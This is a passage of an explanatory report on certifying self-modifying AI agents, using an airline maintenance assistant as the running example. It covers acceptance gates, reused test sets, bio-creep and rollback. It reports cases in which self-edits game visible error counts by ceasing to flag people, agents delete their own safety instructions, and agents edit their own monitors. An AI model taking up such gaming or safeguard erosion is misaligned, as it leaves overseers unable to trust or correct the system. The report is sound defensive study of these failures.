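The old scaffold then flags too many people. One program tries to repair it by changing a single threshold or clause. If it fails three times in a row on the same kind of error, a second program may replace the whole check with another from a fixed library. Both have to pass the same gate, which tests each candidate on past cases. Let n be the number of cases in which the error in question is possible, b the number that the candidate corrects and c the number that it newly gets wrong. The estimated gain is

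g = (b − c) / n

The gate admits the candidate only if g − 1.96 × (standard error of g) is above zero and the candidate gets wrong at most 0.5% of the cases the current scaffold gets right.

The gate rejected one candidate that would have ignored official designations. The candidate easily met the first condition, removing 287 false alarms and adding 4 among 4,561 cases, a gain of 6.2 percentage points. But it also made 864 of 6,696 correct answers (12.9%) wrong, mostly by clearing people the agent should have flagged.

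Akhtyamov ran each of the three reinterpretations at three levels of severity, ten times each, which makes 90 runs.

| Version | Changes proposed | Admitted | Harmful changes admitted | Runs that missed over 10% of true flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the gate | 7,449 | 144 | 0 | 0 |
| With only a check on visible errors | 5,353 | 550 | 309 | 49 |
| With the gate, but using answers under the old rule | 8,490 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

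The second version kept any change that reduced the errors visible in recent work. In the simulation, analysts reviewed every flag but only 5% of cleared cases, so they found the false alarms but few of the cases the system should have flagged. The easiest way to reduce visible errors was to stop flagging people. A workshop has a similar imbalance, because everyone notices when a fault comes back, but hardly anyone finds out that a mechanic replaced a good valve.

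The third version shows how a gate can fail by being too strict. It rejected the exactly correct repair 470 times because the repair was wrong according to the old answers. Before the agent can adapt by itself, a person has to decide what now counts as correct by writing the new rule and relabeling the past cases. For the assistant, someone would have to update the test answers whenever a manufacturer redesigns a part.

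The gate also blocked good changes even when it had the right answers. In the most severe version of the ownership-chain rule, it stopped the correct replacement in five of ten runs. The simulation gave every version of the agent random errors, and these pushed the replacement over the 0.5% limit. Raising the limit to 1% let the correct replacement through in all ten runs without admitting a harmful change. When Akhtyamov removed the library of replacement checks, the first program made 1,890 proposals for the ownership-chain rule and the gate admitted none. No threshold can express that rule, so the bounded-range design could fail on it too.

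The study is only a first test, because it involved no language model. The agent followed a fixed rule, and the proposals came at random from a short list that contained the right answer. Free-text notes would be a much harder test. The gate and the later audit also used cases from the same stream of data, so a change that passed one would nearly always pass the other. Even if the 144 admissions had been independent, finding no harmful ones would show only that the harmful share was probably below about 2%.

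### How errors accumulate

A gate that rarely admits a harmful change may still let one through over years of use. If it admits each harmful change with a probability of 5%, the chance that at least one of 20 independent harmful proposals passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the assistant proposed 20 notes a day and one in ten was harmful, it would make 20 harmful proposals in ten days.

This calculation assumes that every proposal is tested on fresh questions. Questions with verified answers are expensive, so developers tend to reuse a small set, which weakens the gate further. Suppose sensor faults are rarer among 40 test questions than in service. A note that plays down sensors will then do well on the test but not in service. The gate admits the note, later proposals build on it, and each new result reveals a little more about which changes raise the score on these 40 questions. The 5% error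 rate no longer holds, because it assumes that proposals have not been fitted to the questions.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares accepting every change that raises the score on a reused test to testing many hypotheses on one data set and keeping whatever looks significant. In one experiment, small language models revised their own prompts when no real improvement was available. Each run kept every change that raised the score on the same 40 questions, which came to 13 to 21 changes. On separate questions, 72% to 100% of those changes did not help.

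PACE replaces this rule with a betting test, which starts with a stake of 1 and compares the old and new versions on the same questions. The stake grows by 50% when only the new version is right and shrinks by 50% when only the old one is. The agent adopts the change if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6). A useless change has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long the test runs. In the experiment, agents using this test adopted fewer than one change per run.

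The 5% limit applies to each proposal separately, so the risk still adds up over a series. The proof also doesn't cover proposals shaped by earlier results on the same questions. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) limits the risk over a series by giving each proposal a shrinking share of one error budget. For example, the first could get 2.5%, the second 1.25% and so on, which keeps the total from exceeding 5%. With this schedule, the twentieth proposal would need 42 wins in a row instead of eight. Other schedules shrink more slowly, but changes to an assistant that learns for years would still get harder and harder to approve.

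Medical statisticians studied this problem before language-model agents existed. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) examined "bio-creep", in which a series of approved updates gradually makes a product worse. They call an update acceptable if it is better on at least one measure and no more than a set margin worse on any other. With a margin of one point, an update could gain 0.1 points in accuracy and lose one point in caution, and the next could do the reverse. Each would be acceptable compared with the version before it, but together they would lower both measures by 0.9 points. Twenty such updates would lower both by nine points, even if no approval involved a statistical error.

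In simulations by Feng and colleagues, bio-creep was common under simple approval policies. Policies that controlled errors across the whole series of updates reduced it and still approved most of the useful ones. However, those policies assumed a constant population. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that their guarantees fail when the data change over time, as an airline's data would because its aircraft age.

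### Harm that a gate doesn't measure

A gate can also pass a change that does no harm today but leaves the system with less protection. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) gave an agent four overlapping instructions against using another person's login details. As long as one instruction worked, deleting another made almost no measurable difference. In one run, a gate that checked every harmful test case in its sample accepted three deletions in a row. Afterwards, the agent still misused login details in only 2.5% of runs. With a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, in the same scaffold, the rate was 57.5%. Two stronger models stayed at 5% or below, so the danger is greatest for an operator that switches to a cheaper, weaker model.

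A larger test can make this worse. Safeguards take time, so deleting one may improve the agent's task score, and a larger sample makes that improvement easier to prove. In a second simulation, one safeguard lowered the agent's task success by about 15 points. All six agents stayed protected when the gate used 20 test tasks, but all six lost the protection when it used 40. Two remedies helped in the study by So and colleagues. Developers can lock the safety instructions so the agent can't edit them, or they can remove each safeguard in turn and accept a change only if the others still prevent the harm.

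Sometimes the gate doesn't work. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, examined a language model that their company used to approve training data. It was supposed to give unbalanced data lower scores, but it returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data were, and the software reported no error. Wang and Qi suggest removing the property a gate is meant to measure and checking that the score changes. An airline could delete a required leak test from a proposed note and see whether the gate still approves the note.

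### Fast memory and slow weights

An applicant can propose different rules for different parts of an agent. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for doing this, recommends updating different layers at different speeds. New facts go into memory first, where people can correct or delete them without retraining. Developers change the weights rarely, only for patterns that have proved stable, and run regression tests (repeats of earlier tests) each time. A governance layer between the two controls what the agent may write and who may retrieve it, records where it came from, and sets when it expires.

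Under this scheme, the assistant could note the valve problem in July, and its developer might train the pattern into the model a year later if it still held. For each update, Abbas and colleagues would measure how often the type of outcome changes:

D = P(old outcome ≠ new outcome)

An outcome here is a category, such as answering, declining or passing the question to a person. If an update changes the category for 12 of 500 test questions, D is 2.4%, and engineers know which 12 to inspect. D stays at zero if the assistant still answers every question but now recommends the wrong part, so engineers have to check the content of the answers separately.

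RADE is a conceptual framework, presented without experiments. Its main weakness for certification is that it assumes fast changes to memory are safer than slow ones. Results from Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that changes to memory can affect behaviour more than weight updates do, so the fast layer may need as much testing as the slow one.

### A monitor and a fallback

The fifth design accepts that some bad changes will get through and limits the damage they can do. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* describes two older ways to do this. Safety envelopes restrict a system to a set of safe outputs, and fallbacks take over when it fails. An ordinary program could compare each of the assistant's answers with the manual. If an answer left out a listed cause or a required check, the program would show the mechanic the manual's list instead. Engineers could verify this program by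 conventional methods, because its requirements don't change when the notebook does.

Abbas and colleagues similarly advise separating what a model writes from what it has authority to do. For example, the assistant might draft a work order for a valve but be unable to send it.

The monitor's errors have to be independent of the agent's. If the assistant gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time and the monitor misses 10% of those answers, dangerous answers get through about 0.1% of the time. But if the monitor is another language model that reads the same notes, it may accept the same wrong diagnosis, and the rate could be close to 1%. The agent must also be unable to edit the monitor, as the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments showed.

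This design protects only against harm that someone can define in advance. Comparing the work with the manual can reveal a missing leak test, but not that this fleet's problem is the sensor rather than the valve, so the airline could still replace a lot of good valves.

### Rollback and records

Every design that keeps a memory needs a way to undo a bad change. Wang and Qi found that restoring a saved copy of a prompt returned an agent's behaviour to normal. When their system had to write a new prompt to reverse the change, the share of tasks with the same outcome as before the change was 16 percentage points lower than normal variation would explain. An airline should therefore save a copy of the agent's whole memory before each update.

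Telling the assistant to ignore its recent notes is a poor substitute for restoring an earlier version of them. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saved a snapshot of an agent's memory at every write and tested the agent with questions about an earlier state. On one benchmark, a small Llama model scored 2.3% when the researchers told it to disregard later information and 36.1% when they restored a snapshot. The system found the right snapshot from a request in everyday language only 20.5% of the time on that benchmark, so mechanics would need to identify snapshots by version number. After a rollback, the system also deletes all later versions. An airline should keep them, because an investigator may want to see the notebook that caused the trouble.

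If the airline discovers in mid-June that a note from early March is wrong, a full rollback to the March notebook would discard about 2,000 later notes, most of them probably sound. Deleting only the wrong note would keep the rest, but Chen and colleagues argue that recovery also has to cover the summaries and other records derived from that note. The airline could instead rebuild the notebook from the repair records without the bad entry, but someone would have to test the new notebook.

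A rollback cannot undo work that mechanics have already done. While the changes that Wang and Qi studied were live, they altered the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation. To find the affected aircraft, the airline needs a log that records, for each piece of advice, the versions of the notebook, model and scaffold that produced it and the notes that the model read. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026) treats prompts, tools and models as linked items with fixed revisions, and the airline could treat the notebook the same way.

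Akhtyamov's gate writes a record before each change takes effect, and each record contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one. If someone removes or reorders a record, the fingerprints no longer match. The records prove what changed, but they don't guarantee that an engineer can reproduce the advice, because the provider of a hosted model may have updated it since. The airline would also have to keep the same model version and save the responses from its tools.

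### Fleets that diverge

An airline with 40 maintenance stations has to decide whether the stations' assistants should share one notebook. If every station uses the same frozen release, 300 test questions cover all of them. If each assistant keeps its own notes, getting the same evidence for every station takes 12,000 questions, and the results go out of date as soon as the notes grow. Separate learning also gives harmful changes more chances to be approved. If each station's gate reviews just one harmful proposal and independently has a 5% chance of admitting it, there is an 87% chance that at least one station admits a harmful change.

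Divergence may be legitimate, since a station near the sea may have more worn valves. The airline could ask every station's assistant the same questions and look into the differences, much as Abbas and colleagues compare successive versions. It would also need each station's version history, because a wrong note at one station may have reached others in a shared update.

If the stations do share a notebook, the airline could limit the spread of mistakes by releasing each new version to two or three stations first. This would delay useful lessons at the other stations by a few weeks, but it would protect most of the fleet from a bad lesson if the first stations found it in time.
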